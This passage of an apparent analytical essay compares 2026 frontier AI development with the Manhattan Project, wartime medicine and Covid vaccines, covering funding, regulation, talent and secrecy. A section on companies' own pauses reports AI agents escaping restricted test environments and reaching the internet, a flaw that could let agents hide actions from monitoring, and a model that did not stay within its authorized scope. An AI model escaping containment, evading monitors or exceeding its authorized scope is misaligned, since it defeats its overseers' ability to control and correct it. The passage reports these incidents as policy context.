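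Each company's research budget is therefore well below the bomb's. OpenAI's $19.2 billion in 2025 was about a sixth of the $122 billion that would match the bomb's peak share of GDP. OpenAI has committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. If 64 percent again goes to research, that would be $32 billion, or about a quarter of the $122 billion. Anthropic's spending on research compute in the first half of 2026 was equivalent to about $12 billion a year.

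A rough upper limit for the industry is much higher. If the five leading developers use less than half of the world's AI compute and spend about two-thirds of their share on research, their research uses less than a third of the total. A third of $725 billion is about $240 billion. As a share of GDP, that is roughly equal to NASA's peak and twice the Manhattan Project's. The real figure is probably lower, since the $725 billion includes warehouses and ordinary cloud computing. The money is also split among rivals who keep many results secret, so some of it pays for duplicate experiments.

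The wartime totals include production, so it isn't entirely fair to leave out what AI companies spend on serving customers. The military bought $3 billion of radar equipment for use in the field, much as AI companies use serving compute to deliver finished models to users. Customers also help pay for research. Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, and Tom's Hardware estimates that it kept 85 cents of each dollar after the cost of serving paying customers, or 66 cents after marketing and fees to sales partners.

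### Who pays, and what if they stopped?

The historian Adam Tooze argues that comparing AI with the Manhattan Project is unhelpful, partly because the funding differs. The bomb was a government project run by technical experts. Technology companies first paid for the AI boom from their own large cash reserves, but they have since turned to Wall Street for money.

The four big companies' combined free cash flow, which is the cash their operations generate minus capital expenditure, fell from $209 billion in the year to September 2025 to $62 billion in the year to September 2026, by Fitzgerald's count. With the software company Oracle included, the group spent $31.8 billion more on property and equipment in its latest quarter than its operations generated, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff*. Microsoft was the only one of the five whose operations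 generated enough cash to cover its spending.

The other companies used savings, borrowed or sold shares. Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* (2026) reports that Alphabet issued $28.7 billion of debt and sold $12.4 billion of shares in the third quarter. Reuters' *Meta raises US$15 billion in five-part US bond sale* reports that Meta sold $15 billion of bonds, including some due in 2031 that pay 5.85 percent interest.

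Investors can also delay funding. In October Meta announced a plan to raise $95 billion by selling shares, about $60 billion of it in a new nonvoting class (Hoffman, 2026, *Meta announces $95B offering to fund AI*). Some shareholders sued because the new class would let Mark Zuckerberg keep voting control while the company sold more shares. Meta agreed not to issue the nonvoting shares during the court case (CNA, *Meta pauses Class C share issuance amid shareholder lawsuit*), and the trial does not begin until April 2027.

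By late 2026 investors were getting nervous. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13 percent in a day in October, after its profits and revenue missed forecasts. In Bank of America's November survey, 52 percent of fund managers expected at least one of the biggest cloud companies to announce a cut in capital spending within six months, and only 16 percent wanted companies to spend more. Reuters' *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout* reports that CoreWeave's bonds were yielding almost 18 percent, a sign that lenders saw a serious risk of default. Anthropic's shares were trading below their $83 offering price days after they went on sale.

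Not everyone expects a retreat. In the Arabic column *استمرار التشاؤم تجاه أسهم الذكاء الاصطناعي غير مبرر* ("Continued pessimism about AI stocks is unjustified"), Peters argues that growth in capital expenditure is slowing and that the large cloud companies can still borrow easily. Peters cites a JP Morgan Private Bank forecast that the companies' combined free cash flow will be lowest in 2027 and turn positive in 2028. Customers also seem committed. PYMNTS surveyed 180 senior technology executives at large American companies between May and July 2026, and none planned to cut their AI budget.

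The government kept funding the Manhattan Project when its cost far exceeded Bush's estimate, and few members of Congress knew what the money was for. By contrast, an AI company whose costs rise that much has to persuade investors again.

If investors withdrew, compute would keep growing, but much more slowly. Berg and Ho assume that chips deliver 30 percent more compute per dollar each year. The table combines that assumption with different changes in a developer's budget.

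| Yearly change in budget | Yearly change in compute bought | Time until a year's budget buys ten times as much |
|---|---|---|
| Triples | × 3.9 | 1.7 years |
| Grows by half | × 1.95 | 3.4 years |
| Stays the same | × 1.3 | 8.8 years |
| Falls by a quarter | × 0.975 | Never |

The first row is close to OpenAI's growth from 2025 to 2026. With a flat budget, achieving the error reduction that scaling laws predict from ten times the compute would take about five times as long. Overall progress would probably slow by less, because researchers could still find better training methods with the chips they had. Developers could also move compute from customers to research, but at least 66 percent of Anthropic's compute spending already goes to research and internal work. Even if it stopped serving customers, it could raise that amount by only about half, and it would lose its revenue.

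The effect would differ between companies. Anthropic could probably keep up its current research without new investors. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* reports that the company made an operating profit of almost $1 billion in the second quarter of 2026. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that, before selling shares to the public, it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. But its five largest compute deals would cost an estimated $103 billion a year on average once suppliers deliver everything, more than twice its yearly revenue at the second-quarter rate. To keep growing, it would therefore need much higher revenue or more outside money.

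OpenAI depends more on investors. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026), citing unnamed sources, reports that the company expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030* describes a plan to spend $856 billion on compute and infrastructure from 2026 to 2030. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026, the same amount as the bomb's scaled peak year. Under the company's own financial model, that money could run out in 2028.

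Long contracts would delay any cut in spending. Anthropic's deals with Broadcom, Google, Amazon and Microsoft come to at least $430 billion, and it cannot cancel them unless the supplier defaults or breaks the terms. Its deal with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is worth up to $120.5 billion, but Anthropic can leave it on 90 days' notice from early 2027. If Anthropic ran out of money, its suppliers would own chips with no one to pay for them.

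Those chips would still work, and Alphabet expects its servers and networking equipment to last six years, so the chips' owners would have reason to rent them out cheaply. After the telecommunications crash of 2001, internet companies similarly got cheap use of fiber-optic cables that bankrupt firms had laid. A slump could give the surviving AI developers cheap compute for a few years but delay the larger data centers they would need next.

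## Which rules were waived, and are there rules to waive in AI?

Money cannot shorten a step that the law requires, so sponsors in a hurry also try to change the rules. Wartime sponsors often did not need to, because many of the rules that would slow such projects today did not exist. By 2020 the rules for new vaccines were extensive, and American officials reordered the required steps more than they removed them. Frontier AI resembles the wartime cases more than the vaccines, because few rules apply to the models themselves.

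### The bomb project

Groves approved the purchase of the Oak Ridge site in Tennessee on September 19, 1942, within days of taking charge. The Army then used a declaration of taking, a court filing that makes the government the owner at once and settles the price later. About 3,000 people had to leave Oak Ridge, some with two weeks' notice, and about 1,500 more lost their homes at Hanford the next year.

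The owners kept their right to be paid, but disputes over payment no longer delayed construction. Juries were still deciding prices at Hanford in 1944, the year the first reactor there started. Settling with every owner first could have delayed the Army by more than a year.

The project also answered to no outside safety regulator. Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission only in 1946, and until then the project's own doctors set its radiation limits. The physicist Enrico Fermi planned to build the first reactor in a forest outside Chicago, but a labor dispute delayed construction there. Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory, let him build it under the stands of the University of Chicago's football field instead. Compton did not ask the university's president because he thought the president would have to refuse. Fermi's team began stacking graphite on November 16, 1942, and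 produced a chain reaction on December 2. By comparison, when the company Kairos Power applied in 2021 to build a small test reactor at Oak Ridge, the US nuclear regulator took a little over two years to issue the construction permit.

In 1945, Hanford's managers saved time by shortening how long used reactor fuel cooled before they extracted its plutonium. The fuel contains iodine-131, which collects in the thyroid gland and has a half-life of eight days. Cooling the fuel for 80 days instead of 32 would leave a sixty-fourth as much iodine, but would delay the first plutonium by about seven weeks. The plant released most of its iodine that year, and people living downwind learned about the releases in 1986, when the government published the records.

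### Medicine and penicillin during the war

No federal rule required American doctors to get consent from the people they experimented on. A 1938 law made companies show the FDA that a new drug was safe, but Congress did not require proof that drugs worked until 1962. Penicillin therefore reached pharmacies without the large trials a new antibiotic would need now.

From 1944, doctors from the University of Chicago and the Army infected more than 400 inmates of Stateville prison in Illinois with malaria to test drugs on them. The inmates had volunteered, and some later received shorter sentences, which makes it hard to say how free their choice was. Deliberate infection saves time because researchers don't have to wait for people to fall ill. If 2 percent of people in a region catch a disease during a trial, researchers must follow 5,000 untreated people to see 100 cases, but they can produce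 100 cases by infecting 100 people.

This did not always work. OSRD also paid for an experiment at the federal prison in Terre Haute, Indiana, where doctors tried to infect 241 inmates with gonorrhea to test ways of preventing it. They could not infect the men reliably and gave up in 1944.

The penicillin companies needed protection from antitrust law, which forbids competitors to conspire against their customers. Officials could prosecute companies that met to share production methods if they also used the meetings to divide the market. A law of June 1942 let the chairman of the War Production Board protect companies from prosecution by certifying that a particular form of cooperation was necessary for the war. Penicillin makers could then exchange results. We don't know how much time this saved, because the companies had other reasons to cooperate, including government contracts and a large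 military order.

OSRD also sped up its own paperwork. According to Gross and Sampat, its contractors almost always started work under a letter of intent, weeks or months before signing a contract. Standard patent clauses gave the government free use of any invention for military purposes, so the military never had to negotiate for a license during the war.

### What the Covid-19 vaccine makers overlapped, and what the FDA kept

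Companies normally test a vaccine in three phases. Phase 1 checks safety in a few dozen people, phase 2 measures the immune response in several hundred, and phase 3 compares the vaccine with a placebo in thousands. A company usually studies the results of one phase before paying for the next.

Moderna began phase 3 on July 27, 2020, before it had full phase 2 results. It had finished enrolling phase 2 volunteers in early July. They were due a second dose 28 days later and a blood test four weeks after that, so the results could not be complete before early September. Starting early saved at least five weeks, and the government's advance orders made it less risky for Moderna. Pfizer and BioNTech combined all three phases in one trial and also began the largest part on July 27.

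The FDA kept the parts of the process that show whether a vaccine works:

- Moderna's phase 3 trial had about 30,000 volunteers and Pfizer's about 44,000, and a random draw decided who received the vaccine.
- Besides meeting the 50 percent efficacy threshold, a vaccine needed a statistical margin of error whose lower end was above 30 percent, so that a lucky result in a small number of cases would not be enough.
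- The company had to follow at least half of its volunteers for two months after their last dose, since most serious side effects of vaccines appear within about six weeks.

The last rule visibly delayed Pfizer by eleven days. The company announced its first efficacy result on November 9 and applied for authorization on November 20, once it had enough safety data.

Unlike the Stateville doctors, who had infected volunteers with malaria, no American company tested a Covid-19 vaccine by infecting volunteers. Britain ran the first study that deliberately infected people with the virus, but not until 2021, and the study didn't test a vaccine.

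### Emergency authorization and liability protection

To get full approval, a company must prove that its vaccine is safe and effective and that it can make it consistently. A 2004 law created a quicker route for emergencies. After the health secretary declares one, the FDA can authorize a product if it is reasonable to believe that it may work, its known benefits outweigh its known risks, and there is no adequate approved alternative. That standard would allow a vaccine with weak evidence, but the FDA asked for much stronger evidence for Covid-19 vaccines. Emergency authorization therefore shortened follow-up and review more than it affected the quality of the trials.

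The FDA reviewed Pfizer's application in three weeks. Its usual target is ten months, or six for urgent products, starting two months after the company applies. Reviewers worked nights and weekends, and they had already read much of the data because companies sent it in as it arrived. Full approval came eight months after the emergency authorization. Pfizer spent part of that time collecting six months of follow-up data, and the FDA might have hurried full approval if people had been waiting for it. Emergency authorization therefore probably saved at most eight months.

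A 2005 law also protected the companies from lawsuits. Once the health secretary invoked it in March 2020, people harmed by a Covid-19 vaccine could sue the maker only for willful misconduct. Anyone else seeking compensation had to apply to a government fund, which has paid very few claims.

The 1976 swine flu program initially lacked such protection. Insurers refused to cover the vaccine makers that summer, and the companies would not supply doses until Congress passed a law in August that let people sue the government instead. The dispute took up about two months. The epidemic never came, and the government stopped the vaccinations in December, partly because some recipients had developed a rare paralysis. Warp Speed's protection probably prevented a similar dispute, but it left people with real injuries worse off.

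Most factory rules also remained in force. In early 2021 workers at a plant in Baltimore contaminated up to 15 million doses of the Janssen vaccine, but the FDA had not yet cleared the plant, so none of those doses reached patients.

The table compares the changes. The savings overlap, so they cannot be added together.

| Change | What it replaced | Rough time saved |
|---|---|---|
| Taking land at Hanford before setting prices | Settling with each owner first | Over a year at most |
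| Short cooling of Hanford fuel | Waiting for the iodine to decay | About seven weeks, if 80 days is the alternative |
| OSRD's letters of intent | Waiting for a signed contract | Weeks or months per contract |
| Moderna's overlapping trials | Waiting for phase 2 results | At least five weeks |
| Emergency authorization for Pfizer | Waiting for full approval | Up to eight months |
| Liability protection in 2020 | Negotiating as in 1976 | Perhaps two months |

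### What an AI company needs permission for

In the United States, a company can release an AI model without a regulator's permission. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a system for government experts to examine frontier models before release, but participation is voluntary, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). China is the main country that does restrict release. Since 2023, companies there have had to register chatbots and similar services with the internet regulator and pass a security assessment before offering them to the public. Under that rule, they can still train models and use them internally.

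A government that wanted faster AI couldn't copy Warp Speed by authorizing models early, because models face no ten-month review that could be cut to three weeks. Companies also choose to overlap testing and release, since they can change a model after millions of people have started using it, whereas a vaccine maker can't change a dose that has already been injected.

The rules that can delay an AI company mostly concern the buildings and equipment it uses. A data center needs land, construction and pollution permits, and a grid connection. Its advanced chips also fall under export rules.

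**Sites.** In July 2025 Trump signed an order to speed up federal permits for data centers that cost at least $500 million or use more than 100 megawatts. The order tells agencies to exempt more projects from environmental review and to offer federal land. This could save about two years for a project that needs a full federal environmental study. But most data centers stand on private land and need permits mainly from states and towns, which the order does not bind. On November 9, 2026, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would change federal permitting further. Voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centers that month, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

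**Power.** On August 3, 2026, Governor Greg Abbott of Texas ordered an audit of data centers waiting to join the state's grid. The same day, the grid operator, ERCOT, stopped approving connections for data centers of 75 megawatts or more. In September Abbott also told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for them. National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* reports that only the permit pause had ended by late November, with permits resuming on November 16. FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* reports that SpaceX soon received one for a $24 billion project. But a company with a permit cannot use the grid until ERCOT connects it, and no one had found a notice lifting the connection pause by November 28.

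In August, the research firm BNEF estimated that the audit could delay 49.8 gigawatts of demand and cost projects up to $15 billion (Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*). The delayed demand would be more than half of the Texas grid's record demand of a little over 90 gigawatts. The real effect is probably smaller, because developers often ask for more connections than they will use. ERCOT's queue held requests for more than 474 gigawatts in August, and in September ERCOT put only 66.4 gigawatts in its top tier.

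The pause could also last longer than planned. ERCOT was due to finish the audit by December 10, and state commissioners were due to discuss it on December 17, four and a half months after the pause began. KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reports that the governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, has promised a moratorium on data centers when she takes office in January.

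**Chips.** The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. The controls slow Chinese developers and leave more chips for everyone else, so lifting them would speed up AI in China and might slow it in the United States. In December 2025 the government agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, and by May 2026 it had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that none had shipped by that point and that Nvidia later halted H200 shipments. On November 16, 2026, the government issued a rule to stop Chinese developers from getting around the controls by renting restricted chips in data centers abroad. Leaders of both parties in the House support adding tighter restrictions to the annual defense bill.

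Wartime governments removed obstacles to building and gave their projects a priority rating for materials. In 2026, the federal government tried to make building easier for AI developers, but a state government blocked them.

### The new duties for developers

Some governments now require the developers of the largest models to assess risks and report accidents. The European Union has the strongest powers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models and order a company to withdraw one. It can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers must do extra safety work on models that pose "systemic risk", which the law presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations.

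California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents within 15 days. New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Illinois also has a frontier AI law. None of these laws requires approval before release, so a developer can do most of the compliance work while it trains the model. The laws slow a company only if it finds a risk it must fix or if a regulator steps in afterward.

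The federal government has tried to remove the state laws. A December 2025 order directed the attorney general to challenge them in court, but Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none of the government's attempts to override them has been by statute. The leading bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the bill's Democratic sponsor is rewriting it so that stricter state laws would survive.

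The bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This would be the first federal power to stop an AI project, and it would not require the company's consent. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, which improves the chances of such a law, but Trump can veto it.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is voluntary. Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the one-page document on September 29, 2026. The companies promised controls to keep models out of systems they should not reach, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor and a review by board members. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on December 3 the companies agreed to hire the auditors by December 31 and set minimum standards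 for their controls by January 31, 2027. A company that misses these dates faces no penalty under the Accord.

### The companies' own brakes

In 2026 two leading developers delayed their own work. OpenAI did so mainly after its AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, broke out of their restricted test environments. In July, hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test. In September, a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet.

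| Company | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for models close to release | Two weeks, announced August 18 |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned training run | Until August 28 |
| OpenAI | Training and much internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, to October 1 |
| OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved |
| Anthropic | Its riskier reinforcement learning environments | Several weeks, announced August 31 |
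| Anthropic | Text-prediction training of its next frontier model | At least six weeks, to January 2027 |
| Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | No end date |

OpenAI used the September pause to have teams of agents try to escape their environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that the agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and barred internet access before it resumed training. A separate review by the AI safety organizations METR and Redwood Research found a weakness that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses in its production safeguards,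 although the two reviewers had not verified this.

Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. The company later moved on to GPT-6.2 Astra, so shelving the model delayed its products more than its research.

Anthropic's longest delay had a different cause. On November 30 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had postponed the next model's main training from November to January to improve security and alignment (how well a model's behavior matches what people intend). He said no incident had prompted the delay. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers moved from improving capabilities to working on safety and security, while smaller experiments continued.

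Losing six weeks in a year may not slow Anthropic much. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported an outside group's finding that the company was developing its AI twice as fast as a year earlier. If Anthropic made no progress for six weeks and worked at that doubled speed for the other 46, it would still achieve about 1.8 times as much as the year before (2 × 46/52).

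### Calls to slow the whole industry

In September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asking the whole industry to slow down until safety research could catch up. A letter titled "Pacing the Frontier" also called for slower development. Amodei proposed that companies first let outside evaluators work inside them with employee-like access, then coordinate on pace, and then seek international cooperation. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the idea within hours.

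American antitrust law is an obstacle to a joint slowdown in AI development. Penicillin makers wanted antitrust protection so they could produce more, whereas AI companies want it so they can agree to develop new products more slowly. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that courts could treat such a deal as competitors restricting output, and that a law protecting joint research covers only part of it. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said the request sounded like "moat-digging", meaning that large companies would use the exemption to keep smaller ones out.

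Officials are more open to cooperation on safety alone. During the pandemic, the Justice Department quickly cleared six drug companies to share information about making antibody treatments. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes the same review process as an option for AI developers, who could share information about dangerous flaws as companies already do with cyberattack warnings. An agreement on how fast to train models would be much harder to justify this way. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that four consumers have already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged agreement to slow AI, using the companies' public statements as evidence.

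In a second essay, in November, Amodei asked Congress for a legal speed limit instead, which would avoid the antitrust problem. It would bar a company from using a much more capable new model to improve later ones for the first 60 to 90 days, with limited exceptions for safety work. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic already applies a 14-day version to itself.

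Such a wait is a serial step that money can't shorten. Suppose a company takes 180 days to build each generation of models, and AI researchers could cut this to 30. The table shows what happens if there is a wait before each new model can help build the next. The numbers are invented.

| Waiting period | Days per generation | Speedup | Most the speedup could ever be |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 6.0 | No limit |
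| 14 days | 44 | 4.1 | 12.9 |
| 60 days | 90 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 90 days | 120 | 1.5 | 2.0 |

The real effect would be weaker, because older models could keep working on the next generation during the wait. The limit would matter most if AI systems did nearly all the research, which Amodei wants to prevent.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied within hours with a proposal to limit how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Companies would have to prove their safeguards at one level before moving to the next. But UA.News notes that they did not say what role the government would have or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

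Critics disagree about whether these proposals go too far or not far enough. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues that Amodei gives a regulator a kill switch without explaining who would control the regulator, and that rules only rich companies can follow would protect those companies from competitors. The blogger thezvi argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is itself racing to build superintelligence, which pushes its rivals to go faster, and that its safety practices are still inadequate.

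Trump promised never to stifle AI, days after he said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes" (Associated Press, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI*, 2026). He has since created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Without a law, each company can only slow itself. Amodei called his six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

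### The risks that wartime leaders accepted

The Manhattan Project's leaders never paused the project for safety. In the summer of 1942, the physicist Edward Teller asked whether an atomic explosion could set off nuclear reactions in the air and burn the atmosphere. Hans Bethe, another physicist on the project, soon found that it could not, and later calculations gave the same answer. The novelist Pearl Buck wrote in 1959 that Compton told her the scientists would have stopped if the chance had been above about three in a million. Bethe denied that there had ever been such a chance. Nobody outside the project checked the work before the test.

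In 2025, Amodei gave a much higher figure for AI, a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly." His number is a personal judgment about many possible disasters over many years, so it cannot be compared directly with a calculation about one explosion. Still, it is striking that a company whose chief executive thinks the risk is this high has delayed one model by six weeks.

The wartime leaders thought delay was the greater danger, because Germany might build a bomb first. But the project did not slow down after Allied investigators found documents in late 1944 showing that Germany was nowhere near having one. By then the project's leaders wanted the bomb for the war against Japan. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos when he concluded that the original reason for the project no longer held, but almost everyone else stayed.

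Los Alamos did change its practices after accidents. In August 1945 the physicist Harry Daghlian dropped a metal brick onto a plutonium core and received a fatal dose of radiation. Experiments by hand continued until May 1946, when the same core gave Louis Slotin a fatal dose, and the laboratory then moved such work to remote controls. OpenAI also introduced its main restrictions after its agents escaped. Anthropic's delay of its next model is the exception, since by Amodei's account no accident came first.

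## Did pooling talent and keeping secrets help, and does either happen in AI?

Daghlian and Slotin were hard to replace because few people knew how to do their work. The wartime projects gathered many such experts into a few laboratories, and accounts usually credit this for part of the projects' speed. The projects also worked in secret, which conflicts with pooling talent, because experts save time by sharing what they know, but sharing increases the risk of leaks.

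### How OSRD found its researchers

In the summer of 1940, Bush's committee surveyed universities about their laboratories, staff and current research. Its members called the list "the Bible" and used it throughout the war. For senior posts they mostly recruited people they already knew. Gross and Sampat think this worked partly because American science was still small, so Bush's network could easily identify the best people in each field. By October 1941, two months before the United States entered the war, OSRD's research involved 78 percent of the country's top physicists and 52 percent of its top chemists.

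OSRD officials looked first for contractors who could produce excellent results quickly with the fewest new staff and buildings. They gave less weight to spreading the work around, and the least to cost. MIT received 23 percent of OSRD's research money and the California Institute of Technology 17 percent. OSRD's leaders expected and accepted criticism for this concentration.

Most researchers did not change employers; radar was the main exception. OSRD paid universities and companies for the work, so a chemist testing malaria drugs could stay in the same laboratory and switch problems. It also paid an allowance for overheads, at first 50 percent of labor costs for universities and 100 percent for companies. Its accountants later concluded that it had overpaid about half of the largest contractors.

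### The radar laboratory and Los Alamos

MIT won the radar laboratory partly because it could attract academic scientists. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) reports that the laboratory grew from 30 physicists to almost 3,900 people by late 1945, slightly less growth than Gross and Sampat report. By either count, the staff doubled about every eight months for nearly five years. AIP also credits the laboratory with designing almost half of the radar the Allies used in the war.

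No country had enough radar experts for growth like that, so the laboratories trained people from other fields. The MIT laboratory's director, Lee DuBridge, was a physicist from the University of Rochester, and his recruits included students and recent graduates. The countermeasures laboratory at Harvard, which began with about 100 people from MIT and grew to 800, retrained biologists and chemists as radar technicians. MIT also exchanged staff with manufacturers so that the engineers who would build a radar set could work on its prototype.

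The bomb project needed many of the same physicists. Hans Bethe and Robert Bacher, for example, left the MIT laboratory for Los Alamos. Ord reports an estimate that 6,000 to 10,000 scientists worked on the bomb, a third to a half of them at Los Alamos. Scientific work took only about 8 percent of the project's budget, but more money could not have added many first-rate physicists before the war ended. The United States had an unusually large supply because it had many well-funded universities and Hitler had driven Jewish scientists out of Europe.

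Ord divides the work on the bomb into "grind", which money and ordinary labor can speed up, and "insight", which depends on a few very able people. He thinks implosion would probably have come too late without John von Neumann, Edward Teller and George Kistiakowsky. Nobody could have known in 1942 that the project would need an explosives expert as badly as it needed nuclear physicists. A large pool of talent is more likely to contain the right person when an unexpected problem appears.

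### Keeping scientists out of the army

The draft threatened to break up these teams. It began in 1940 and took about 200,000 men a month at its height. Local boards decided whom to spare, and even for a man working on a war project, the employer had to show that nobody else could do his job.

*The Draft and the Bomb (1942)* (Wellerstein, 2012) describes how secrecy made it harder for the bomb project to keep its specialists out of the draft. Officials had to persuade local draft boards that a young man was irreplaceable without saying what he was working on, and some boards suspected draft dodging. In one letter, officials told a draft director in Missouri that a man was a "cyclotron engineer" at the Chicago laboratory. Anyone who collected such letters could have worked out which specialists the project needed and where they were.

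In September 1942 Norman Hilberry, an associate director of the Chicago laboratory, also argued that drafting its workers was a security risk. Even junior assistants knew what the laboratory was trying to do, so the enemy could learn a great deal by capturing one on the battlefield. He added that he could find few women with the right physics training, and that some of the young men were supervising crews of high school boys. By October Groves had authorized automatic deferments for the project's workers, which required letting draft officials know that a large and very secret project existed.

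The Library of Congress guide *Technical Reports and Standards* describes thousands of draft deferments for experts on weapons research. But Stone writes in *Student Draft Deferment and US Higher Education* that neither working scientists nor science students were exempt from military service. Both can be true, because a deferment protected one person in one job, not the whole profession. The country kept the scientists it needed at the time but ended the war without a large reserve of trained scientists.

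### The British mission

Some of the most valuable expertise came from Britain. In September 1940 Henry Tizard, a government scientist, led a mission to the United States with data, blueprints and prototypes of British military technology, which he offered in exchange for the same from the Americans. Britain needed American factories because it could not build everything it had invented while fighting for survival.

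The cavity magnetron was the most important item. The mission demonstrated it to members of Bush's microwave committee at the private laboratory of the committee's head, the financier and physicist Alfred Loomis. Research at MIT began about two months after the mission arrived. The two countries also exchanged work on the proximity fuze, which sets off a shell near its target.

The cooperation then became routine. OSRD opened an office in London, the British opened one in Washington, and the MIT laboratory set up a branch in England beside the British radar researchers. The branch's staff of about 100 could see how the equipment performed in combat and report back.

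Sharing information did not help when the recipient failed to pass it on. In the summer of 1941 Britain sent the United States the MAUD report, which concluded that a uranium bomb was practical. Lyman Briggs, who ran the American uranium committee, filed it away without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British program, came to the United States to find out why nobody had answered and told Ernest Lawrence about the results. The two men then pressed Washington for a larger effort, and Roosevelt approved one in October.

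### What compartmentalization cost

Groves compartmentalized the bomb project, telling people only what they needed to know for their own jobs. Most of the 125,000 workers did not know they were helping to build a bomb. The rule protected the project if one worker talked or defected, but it also stopped people from noticing problems that spanned compartments.

Oak Ridge came close to a serious accident for this reason. The plant's staff knew roughly how much uranium-235 a bomb would need, and they kept far less than that in any one place. Nobody had told them that water slows neutrons, and that slow neutrons split uranium-235 much more readily, so a much smaller amount can start a chain reaction in a solution. The physicist Emilio Segrè visited from Los Alamos and found the plant storing uranium dangerously. Richard Feynman, then a young physicist at Los Alamos, later recalled that Oppenheimer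 sent him to explain the problem and to say that Los Alamos could not take responsibility for the plant's safety unless its staff knew how the neutrons behaved. The engineers then redesigned parts of the plant, which they could have designed correctly at first if they had known.

Feynman also described a computing group at Los Alamos whose members operated punch-card machines without knowing what the numbers were for. They finished three problems in nine months. After Oppenheimer got permission to tell them about the bomb, they worked longer hours, invented better methods, and finished nine problems in three months, a ninefold increase in their monthly rate. This is one man's memory of one small group, and practice must have helped too, but it shows how much secrecy can slow work.

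Oppenheimer had already limited this problem inside Los Alamos by holding regular meetings where scientists could discuss the whole project. The Army controlled what left the site, and censors read the mail. OSRD made a similar compromise. Its divisions could share members when their problems overlapped, but otherwise told each other only what the work required.

Secrecy helps a project only by slowing down its rivals. Leo Szilard, the physicist who first thought of a nuclear chain reaction, persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish his finding that graphite would work in a reactor. German scientists measured graphite incorrectly, ruled it out and had to rely on scarce heavy water. It is unclear how much Szilard's secrecy mattered, because Soviet physicists published the correct properties of graphite in an American journal in 1940, and Ord finds no sign that the Germans noticed.

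### How Soviet spies got around it

The Soviet Union gained far more from spying than from reading journals. By one Soviet estimate, its spies passed on about 10,000 typed pages about the bomb. The table shows how quickly four important discoveries reached Moscow, using Ord's dates.

| Discovery | When the Americans or British had it | When the Soviets got it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A uranium bomb is practical (the MAUD report) | July 1941 | September 1941 | 2 months |
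| A reactor can run on natural uranium | December 1942 | March 1943 | 3 months |
| Reactors make plutonium, which works in a bomb | Early 1941 | March 1943 | About 2 years |
| Detailed design of the implosion bomb | February 1945 | October 1945 | 8 months |

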